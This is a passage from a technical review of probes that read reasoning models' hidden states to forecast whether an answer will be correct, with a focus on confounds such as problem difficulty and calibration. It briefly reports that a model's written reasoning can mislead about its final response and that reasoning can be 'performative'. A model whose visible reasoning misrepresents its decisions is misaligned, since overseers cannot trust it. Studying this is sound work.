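The last step is to check how well you can predict without the hidden states. In Kirin's GSM8K test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.745, while length and token confidence (how probable the model considered the tokens it sampled) together reached 0.731. Combining all of these signals gave 0.797, so the hidden states helped, but much less than you would expect from the probe's score alone.

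Subhnil and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a classifier that reads eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and where its final answer appears. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.773 and the probe had 0.809. They had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe led by at least 0.05, and it fell short of that for both models. Once they removed the influence of five surface variables, including length and difficulty, the 8B probe's AUROC fell to 0.722.

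In principle, hidden states can't contain more information about the outcome than the prefix, because the model computes them from the prefix. A probe's advantage is that the model has already extracted that information. This advantage looks smaller when the probe is compared with a more capable text-only predictor. When Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on the logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, but a fine-tuned language model given the same tokens did about as well as the probe.

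The difficulty of the question is also a strong alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. On 1,164 further logic questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. The probe had still picked up something about the attempt itself, since in 74% of 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct answer higher. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* notes that few studies reporting positive probe results control for difficulty at all, which matters for the studies below.

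### Judging the answer reached so far

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe can identify correct intermediate answers in a reasoning trace. They used six open reasoning models, which were QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5B to 70B parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk, if there was one, and compared it with the correct answer. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the last token of each chunk.

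The probe's target is therefore the correctness of the intermediate answer in that chunk, which is closer to the correctness of a forced answer than to $V$. This target can differ a lot from $V$. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for the 8B Llama model on MATH imply that about 70% of its intermediate answers were right, while 88.6% of its final answers were. Some of that gap probably comes from wrong answers that the model later corrected, and some may arise because failing traces contain more intermediate answers.

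When training and test problems came from the same source, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the 32B distilled model on AIME. (Their transfer results give a slightly lower figure, 0.67, for the 8B Llama model on logic.) The ECE was between 0.01 and 0.14. The 32B model's AIME result is based on only 104 chunks from 25 problems because they discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which probably removed some of the hardest problems.

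On AIME, the probe on the 8B Llama model could rank the model's intermediate answers, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its probabilities were no better than the base rate. The probe's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the answers in the test were right. Always forecasting 12% would give a Brier score of about 0.106, and the probe's was 0.11.

Moving a probe to other problems hurt its probabilities more than its ranking. These are the results for the 8B Llama model:

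| Probe trained on | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH | AUROC on AIME | AUROC on logic | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 | – | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its calibration error was three times as large. Base rates are a likely cause. In the training data, 71% of the intermediate answers on GSM8K, 77% on MATH and 44% on logic were correct, so probes trained on these datasets would tend to greatly overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is correct.

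Transfer also varied between models. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K. For the 32B distilled model, a probe trained on logic reached 0.89 on MATH. The tables for these models list the same baseline scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. These scores appear to be the 8B Llama model's, so the gains and losses printed next to each result aren't reliable.

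Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden states of the 8B Llama model on MATH before it stated its next answer. Accuracy was about 65% when the probe read the state 10% of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through, and 74% at 95%, compared with a peak of 79%. They take this as evidence that the states encode whether a future answer will be right. The accuracy figures are weak support, since calling every answer correct would have scored about 70%, roughly the same as the probe halfway through. AUROC also rose as the answer approached, which is better evidence because a constant guess always scores 0.5.

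They then used the probe to stop reasoning at the first answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8B Llama model wrote 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. At roughly equal token counts, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

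Correctness was much harder to read from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wasn't trained on long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the instruct model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model. That difference could explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing their probes with predictions from length, token confidence or a text classifier, so it's unclear how much any of these scores depended on the hidden states.

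### Forecasting the outcome of the whole solution

Afzal and colleagues predicted whether the final answer would be correct, which makes their work a more direct test of forecasting. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), a collection of olympiad problems and cn-k12 (Chinese school exams). They ran the models at temperature zero, so the true $V$ of every prefix was exactly 0 or 1. For each pair of model and dataset, they trained a probe with three hidden layers on 10,000 balanced examples. Their baseline was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, given the same text.

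The table gives accuracy before the model wrote anything and after 90% and 100% of its response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Policy and problems | BERT, 0% | Probe, 0% | BERT, 90% | Probe, 90% | Probe, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 61.1 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
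| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Before generation, when both were predicting from the problem alone, the probe did better than BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. BERT was probably too weak to show how much can be predicted from the text. Its accuracy on Llama's solutions fell as more of the solution became available, which suggests that it couldn't follow the mathematics.

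Using more of the solution clearly improved predictions for Llama on AQuA and gave a smaller gain for Mistral on olympiad problems, but made almost no difference for Llama on olympiad or cn-k12 problems. For Mistral on AQuA, most of the improvement came in the last tenth of the response, where the answer usually appears. Mistral's failed attempts also often contained suggestions that the question itself was wrong. BERT could detect these, and it slightly outperformed the probe at 90% of the response.

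On AQuA, the probe's accuracy after 10% of the response fell to 51.5% for Llama and 54.4% for Mistral, below its accuracy before any reasoning. Extra text can't remove information about the outcome, so the drop must come from how the probe extracted that information. A likely reason is that the 0% reading always came at the end of the prompt, while the 10% reading could come in the middle of a sentence.

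Afzal and colleagues argue that where later text doesn't improve the probe's accuracy, the model may have encoded the important information early. Llama's hidden states partly support this, since the early ones resembled the final ones more closely on olympiad and cn-k12 problems than on AQuA. But when they interrupted Llama on 100 olympiad problems and asked for an immediate answer, the answer halfway through matched the final one only 28% of the time. The share of correct answers rose from 22% halfway through to 33% near the end. Llama was evidently still working out its answers while the probe's accuracy stayed flat.

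A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned which problems Llama tends to fail. Responses were limited to 512 tokens and averaged 402 on olympiad problems, so the probe may also have partly learned which problems need long solutions.

### Recovering the answer before the model states it

Boppana and colleagues predicted which answer the model would give, regardless of whether it was right. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. They trained attention probes on randomly chosen prefixes of MMLU traces, so the probes had to work at any point in the reasoning.

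Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with forced answers and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the model's choice from the text so far. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the eventual choice well from the start of the reasoning, while Gemini matched them only later. They call this *performative* reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing out its deliberation after its answer has effectively settled. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% throughout.

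The gap between the probes and Gemini comes partly from the instructions. Gemini had to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a clear leaning, while the probes always gave one of the four options. An early "N/A" counts as a miss even though it may describe the text accurately.

On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between tasks was weaker. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which may explain some of their low early accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answers don't depend on that training and showed the same pattern.

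Probes were also more accurate on larger models. Averaged over positions in MMLU traces, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for a 1.5B distilled model, 73% for a 32B one and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. Larger models probably know more of these answers without having to reason.

These probes forecast correctness only indirectly. If a probe gives option B a 95% chance of being the final answer, the model's chance of success is at most 5 percentage points above the chance that B is right, which the probe doesn't estimate. Stopping early therefore keeps about the accuracy the model would have had, along with its confident mistakes. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

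### Probes in place of process reward models

Ni and colleagues built probes to replace PRMs while using much less compute. Their probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while common PRMs have 1.5 to 8 billion. It takes the hidden states from all layers for every token in a step, passes them through one small transformer layer, averages the results and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Because the probe detects errors in steps, its score has the same limits as an error-finding PRM's score when used to forecast whether the final answer will be correct.

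The training data contained about 32,000 solutions to PRM800K problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the policy itself labelled every step, with access to the reference answer. The method doesn't require sampled continuations or human labels, but in these experiments it did require reference answers.

The table compares two versions of the probe with two 7B PRMs on steps and solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote with its long reasoning mode turned off. The measure of error detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages, over different thresholds, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Random scores would get about 0.13 in mathematics and 0.37 in the other domains, planning and general knowledge.

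| Verifier | Errors found, mathematics | Errors found, other domains | Accuracy, best of several solutions | Accuracy, beam search | Time for 500 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 | 62.3% | 73.2% | 14 s |
| Probe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 61.9% | 76.6% | 13 s |
| Qwen PRM, filtered labels | 0.514 | 0.595 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 34 s |
| Qwen PRM, human labels | 0.500 | 0.594 | 61.0% | 71.6% | 37 s |

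The probes nearly matched the PRMs in mathematics and did better elsewhere, which makes sense because these PRMs were built for mathematics. The advantage in choosing among complete solutions was under 1.5 points, and a single solution already averaged 59.8%. The advantage was larger in beam search, probably because it uses the scores at every step.

The results are less favourable for long reasoning, where monitoring that uses little compute would be most useful. With Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, using the probe to choose among ten solutions gave an average accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 52.8% for a single solution. Choosing the solution with the highest token probability, which needs no training, did equally well, and the best PRM reached 63.0%.

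Training one probe takes only about four hours on a single GH200, a high-end Nvidia processor, although a version that reads attention weights takes 32 hours. Ni and colleagues put the cost of labelling the 32,000 solutions with DeepSeek-R1 at about $200 in their account of training costs, but at more than $2,000 in their discussion of limitations. Unlike a PRM, a probe must be retrained for each new policy, because the meaning of a hidden state is specific to the model that produced it.

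Combining the probe's score with that of a process reward model (PRM) raised error detection on MATH from 0.586 to 0.613. The hidden states evidently contain some information that the PRM's score doesn't capture, even though the PRM is given the same text. In another test, the probe screened each step and passed only the doubtful ones to the PRM, which matched the PRM's own score on MATH while skipping about 56% of its evaluations.

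In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used the same method to predict whether a model's final response would be safe. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of open reasoning models. The probes did significantly better than people, strong language models and text classifiers that read the written reasoning, which was sometimes misleading about the final response. The probes also worked on early parts of the reasoning, and the results held across several model families and safety benchmarks.

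## Testing whether a predictor reads the attempt or only the problem

A probe can have a high AUROC without measuring how an attempt is going. If it detects which problems are hard and gives every attempt at them a low score, it will usually be right. A score like that helps decide which problems need more compute. But it can't help you choose between two attempts at the same problem, and it gives no reason to restart a low-scoring attempt, because the new attempt would get the same low score.

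### A forecast after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained linear probes on the last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after 4 to 512 tokens of reasoning. After four tokens, the probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.84. David concluded that a model assesses its chance of success almost as soon as it starts to reason.

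The data came from 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. About 73% of the correct traces and 18% of the incorrect ones came from the easy half, so a score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

David also tested the probe within each half. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it had learned more than the two-way split. But problems within each half still vary in difficulty, so its predictions could still reflect the problem rather than the attempt. The baselines don't rule this out either. They used the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the prefix, which hardly varies between traces cut at the same point, and together they reached an AUROC of at most 0.59.

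The model generated only one trace per problem, at temperature zero, so the problem determines the whole trace. Anything the probe detects in the trace is therefore also a fact about the problem, and no analysis of these data can separate information about the attempt from information about the problem.

### Splitting the pooled score

Yigit Utku Bulut disputes David's interpretation in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, the same work that compared continuing a trace with restarting it. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. In some pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the rest they are at different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share of same-problem pairs, then

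$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

A score that depends only on the problem is tied on every same-problem pair, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a simple example. A model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and gets nine right on one and one right on the other. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easier problem and 0 to every attempt at the harder one. There are ten correct and ten incorrect attempts, which make 100 pairs:

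| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | Harder problem | 81 | 81 |
| Easier problem | Easier problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder problem | Harder problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder problem | Easier problem | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the score doesn't separate right attempts from wrong ones within either problem.

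In this example, 18% of the pairs come from the same problem. With more problems, this share becomes very small. Zhou and colleagues measured it for five open models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, using a score based on the model's confidence in its top choice of token. On average, 99.05% of pairs came from different problems. The score ordered 80.1% of different-problem pairs correctly but only 58.3% of same-problem pairs, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Perfect ordering within every problem would have raised the pooled AUROC to only about 0.803 if the other pairs had stayed the same. With one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no same-problem comparisons.

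### The same kind of probe within problems

Bulut made those comparisons on a public collection of traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the text through a 4-bit copy of the model to recover the hidden states, then trained a probe using David's recipe. Bulut computed the pooled AUROC from eight attempts per problem (1,024 traces) and the within-problem AUROC from all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. Those 22 problems account for 94% of the failures in the collection.

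| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | Within-problem AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919) | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 (0.503 to 0.835) | 0.481 (0.461 to 0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461 to 0.706) | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422 to 0.702) | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.425 to 0.664) | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428 to 0.656) | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

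At four tokens the pooled result matches David's, but the same probe is at chance within problems. The averages in the last column give more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting every pair equally gives 0.515 at four tokens, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562, which is still consistent with chance.

Bulut's results match David's only for the first few tokens. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while Bulut's had fallen to 0.59 by token 16. The experiments used different models, and David's traces were capped at 512 tokens, compared with 32,000 in the public collection. In David's data, 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at the cap, so many failures may be traces that ran out of tokens. Signs that a problem needs a long solution would then predict failure, and those signs may stay detectable for longer. Bulut's experiment shows that a pooled AUROC of 0.85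 can come almost entirely from differences between problems, which makes the same explanation likely for David's result but can't confirm it.

Bulut describes the early signal as an echo of the prompt. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) offers some support, finding that reasoning models begin by summarising the problem. This phase lasted 95 tokens on average in one dataset, and how well a slightly perturbed model could predict its text tracked the problem's difficulty. However, the signal in Bulut's probe had mostly disappeared by token 16, well before such a summary would end. By then, the hidden states of the last four tokens may mostly reflect the words the model is writing.

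#### Predicting without reading the trace

Bulut also tested how well you can predict an attempt's outcome from other attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, the success rate of the other attempts predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to go on. The AUROC was 0.917 on 64 questions from GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B. On the 128 MATH problems it was 0.981, well above the probe's 0.849.

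This predictor can't be used on a new problem, because it needs other attempts at the same problem that someone has already marked. It shows how high a score can get without any information from the trace. Within a problem, it always scores failed attempts above correct ones, because it leaves out the attempt being scored. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each correct attempt has eight successes among the other nine, while the failed attempt has nine. The predictor's within-problem AUROC is therefore zero, so a probe's within-problem AUROC should be compared with chance level, 0.5, instead.

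#### A test fixed in advance

For the other test, Bulut fixed the analysis before seeing the results and used new traces by Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. The baseline predictor used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple statistics of its text and which model was answering. A second predictor also used 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and how much its hidden states moved. On 33 held-out traces, this addition raised the AUROC for eventual success from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.054 to +0.167.

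That interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion, since it doesn't rule out a gain of 0.167, which would be large. For Gemma, the baseline was already perfect on its 16 traces, so no improvement was possible. When Bulut instead predicted whether the model could solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens, adding the early signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, though the interval for the change again included zero. The within-problem results on the public traces are much stronger evidence.

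### How much the question gives away

A fair test needs a strong baseline that uses only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a test can mislead without one. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about events after it, the model will get most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe that only detects mentions of 2025 will seem to detect correctness. The study counts hidden states as evidence only to the extent that they outperform a classifier using prompt features such as year, topic, length and keywords.

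In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they averaged the states for trivia questions the model got right and did the same for those it got wrong. They then scored each new question by where its state fell along the line between the two averages. The AUROC on trivia was between 0.73 and 0.83. A classifier given only an embedding of the question's text, from a separate OpenAI model, did better for five of the six models. The hidden-state method generally transferred better to other factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on naming a city's country.

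When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia probes to GSM8K, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60. David takes this as a sign that mathematics is hard to predict from the question, which would make predicting correctness after four tokens more impressive. But these probes had never been trained on mathematics, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report decent results when training and testing on the same dataset.

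Probes trained on mathematics do much better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also read hidden states before generation, and compared them with the question's length and with TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. These are average AUROCs over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025:

| Model and outcome | Hidden states before generation | Word counts | Question length |
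|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, majority of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, majority of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The best result equals David's 0.84 without using any reasoning tokens. The models and problems differ, so a probe applied before generation might not match David's result on the same data. But anyone who claims that a predictor reads the attempt should compare it with such a probe on the same data.

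Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that longer reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to read beforehand. This is plausible, since more of the outcome then depends on the reasoning itself, but these averages are weak evidence for it. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B got 93.3% of them right at its high setting, so a third of the average for that setting depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A small neural network reading the same hidden states scored 0.76, compared with the probe's 0.64.

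Official difficulty levels are a weaker baseline because they reflect how hard people find the problems. On problems from the AMC, another American competition, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted failures by GPT-OSS-20B better than human difficulty ratings did. Bulut acknowledges that a probe applied before generation would have been a stronger baseline in the test fixed in advance.

### When information about the attempt appears

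Before the first token, every attempt at a problem has the same $V$, so no score can do better than 0.5 within problems. By the end, the outcome depends on the answer the attempt has produced. Information about the attempt must therefore appear somewhere along the trace, and experimental results can differ only on when it appears.

Even a perfect forecast would gain little from a typical early token. If the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, and the chance of success is 0.535 after one and 0.465 after the other, knowing both values exactly gives an AUROC of only 0.535. So a probe that does no better than chance after four tokens may not have missed anything important.

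Some opening tokens do affect trace length, however. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama reasoning models wrote much longer traces on GSM8K when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the experimenters forced traces for the same questions to start with each of these words. The experimenters did not measure correctness, but a longer trace is less likely to finish under a tight token cap.

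#### Three separable problems

To check whether the pooled probe had missed information about attempts because differences between problems dominated its training, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, then tested on unseen problems. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

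Probes trained separately on each problem gave less uniform results. Three of the 22 problems had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after four tokens. On the first two, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones, because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. The evidence for the third is weaker, because it had only 17 failures and the highest AUROC among the 22 problems reached as much as 0.76 by chance when Bulut shuffled the labels. The three problems account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, so early warning signs appeared mainly on problems the model rarely failed.

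#### Pairs of answers to the same question

Kirin's probe on logic questions, described earlier, showed a clearer difference after 48 tokens of reasoning. It succeeded on 74% of 73 same-question pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), which is better than chance.

This doesn't seem to require the hidden states. A word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. On all 237 available pairs, it scored 76% and the probe scored 71%. Both could be detecting how soon the model will commit to an answer. The wrong answer came earlier in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others.

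The effect is also not established outside this model and task. The probe chose the correct answer in 53% of 253 GSM8K pairs and, on a related version of the model, in 57% of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include chance.

#### Candidates for the next token

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different next tokens after the same prefix, which controls for the reasoning so far as well as the problem. They chose 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one trace per problem, they picked a point where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. They then sampled 128 continuations after each candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, for a total of 347,520.

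The probe used the model's activations at the candidate token to predict whether that token's success rate would be above or below the average for the prefix. For pairs with measured success rates at least eight percentage points apart, the probe's AUROC was 0.587. The token's probability gave 0.509, and a probe given only the token's identity gave 0.522.

The score of 0.587 is too optimistic because it is the best of several hundred combinations of layer, activation type and number of features, although features chosen this way also worked at other points in the same traces, with AUROCs of 0.573 to 0.605. Noise in the measured success rates has the opposite effect. The best and worst candidates for a prefix differed by 7.3 points on average, but with 128 continuations each, the best and worst of five candidates with identical chances near 0.5 would appear to differ by about ten points. Many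 of the pairs must therefore be in the wrong order in the reference data, which would lower any probe's score.

Yang and colleagues then used the probe to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain points per trace, on 100 problems held out from its training. The success rate of continuations rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points for the gain. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%. This is modest evidence that the activations contain information about the consequences of a choice that can't be obtained from the question alone.

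#### Near the end of the trace

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model's certainty over short opening stretches was close to chance at separating correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, while its certainty over equally short stretches at the end did better. The average within-question AUROC was 0.615 for certainty over the whole trace and 0.633 for certainty over the answer tokens. The whole-trace result varied by model, with an AUROC of 0.674 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

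The same certainty score was better at comparing questions. In 74.0% of question pairs, the score was higher for the question the model solved more often. The figure fell to 66.6% when Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts, so part of the advantage came from questions the model always or never solved.

Even a probe placed right before the answer can mostly reflect the question rather than the attempt. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested one on factual questions with Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. When comparing answers to the same question, the probe had AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637, respectively. On every dataset, this within-question AUROC was lower than the pooled one, by 0.07 to 0.24. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. This isn't surprising for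 factual recall, because the model has either learned the fact or hasn't, and reasoning changes little.

#### Answers within a single trace

Bulut's criticism applies less directly to Zhang and colleagues, whose probes judged the intermediate answers in a trace. One trace can contain both right and wrong answers, and a score based only on the problem would be the same for all of them. Zhang and colleagues can therefore argue that their data include differences that the problem's difficulty can't explain.

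They could make this reply, but their published AUROCs pool answers from all problems, so the scores don't show how much of the accuracy comes from those differences. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would shrink the reported results substantially. Measuring AUROC between answers in the same trace would test this. But later answers are more likely to be right because the model has corrected earlier mistakes, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far the reasoning has got. Its AUROC should therefore be compared with that of a baseline that uses only the answer's position in the trace.

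### Why later positions contain harder problems

Measuring a predictor at several points in a trace introduces another complication, because traces on easy problems finish early. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems, always finishing within 400 tokens, and 30% of hard problems, always taking more than 600. With equal numbers of each, a score based only on whether a problem is easy has an AUROC of 0.81 at token 100. At token 500 only hard problems are left, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 even though no trace's score has changed.

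David noticed this effect, known as *survivorship*. The number of traces fell from 1,500 at four tokens to 566 at 512, and most of those left failed. The probe's AUROC also fell, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant within the easy and hard halves. David therefore attributes the decline in AUROC to the changing mix of problems.

Survivorship can't explain the early decline in Bulut's experiment, because the pooled AUROC had already dropped from 0.849 to 0.548 by 128 tokens, when every trace was still running. But survivorship can affect comparisons within a problem as well as pooled ones. By 512 tokens, one of Bulut's 22 problems had no failed attempts left to compare.

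To see whether a predictor improves as it reads more, you can compare its results at every position on the same traces, using only those that reach the latest position. This makes the comparison between positions fair, but it selects traces by their final length, which isn't known while a trace is still running. To judge a live monitor, you can instead report its results at each position on all traces still running there, along with the number of those traces and their success rate.

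### A test protocol

These checks need more sampling than most of the studies above did, but no new methods:

1. **Split by question.** As described earlier, this keeps a probe from recognising the test questions.
2. **Train a question-only baseline.** Use the same model's outcomes on the same training questions. Include features of the text and, if you have access to the model, a probe on its hidden states before generation. Report how much the full predictor adds.
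3. **Sample several attempts per problem.** Use a nonzero temperature and the token budget you will use in practice. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts include both a success and a failure only 34% of the time, and 16 attempts do so 81% of the time.
4. **Report within-problem AUROC.** State how many problems had both outcomes and how you weighted them. Calculate the interval by resampling problems, because attempts at one problem aren't independent.
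5. **Train a text-only baseline on the same prefix.** Start with word counts, then try a fine-tuned language model. If either matches the probe within problems, the probe may still use less compute, but its accuracy isn't evidence of anything hidden from a reader of the text.

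## Calibration as the prefix grows

A predictor can output the wrong probabilities even when its input includes the attempt so far as well as the problem. Forecasts made partway through a trace have to be calibrated at each prefix length separately, such as at 500 tokens and at 5,000.

What should change with length is how far the forecasts spread. Before the first token, a calibrated forecast equals the policy's success rate on the problem. As the attempts diverge, the forecasts should move towards 0 and 1. Here is how that could look for a problem the policy solves 60% of the time:

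| Point in the trace | Calibrated forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 for every attempt | 0.240 |
| Middle | 0.80 for half the attempts, 0.40 for the rest | 0.200 |
| Late | 0.95 for 60% of attempts, 0.075 for the rest | 0.056 |

The average forecast is 0.60 in every row, as the martingale rule requires, and the ECE is zero in every row. Only the Brier score shows that the later forecasts are more useful. If you group identical forecasts together, the score splits into three parts:

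$$\text{Brier} = \bar y(1-\bar y) \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - \bar y_b)^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the overall success rate. Always stating the overall success rate gives a score of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. Sorting prefixes into groups with different success rates lowers the score, and miscalibration raises it.

A predictor that output 0.60 at every point, like the constant forecaster in the earlier comparison, would keep its ECE at zero, but its Brier score would stay at 0.24. Park and colleagues warn that binned calibration measures can give good scores to predictors that collapse to a constant forecast like this. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the Brier score and a constant forecast's scores for comparison.

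Pooling all positions into one ECE also lets errors at different lengths cancel. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.70 to two equally large sets of prefixes, early ones that succeed 50% of the time and late ones that succeed 90% of the time. The pooled success rate is 0.70, so the ECE is zero, although the forecasts are off by 0.20 at both positions. Long traces dominate the pooled ECE. If you make a forecast every 100 tokens, a 10,000-token trace contributes 100 prefixes and a 500-token trace only five. And because easy problems tend to finish early, the success rate among the traces still running changes with length.

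### Calibration between two answers

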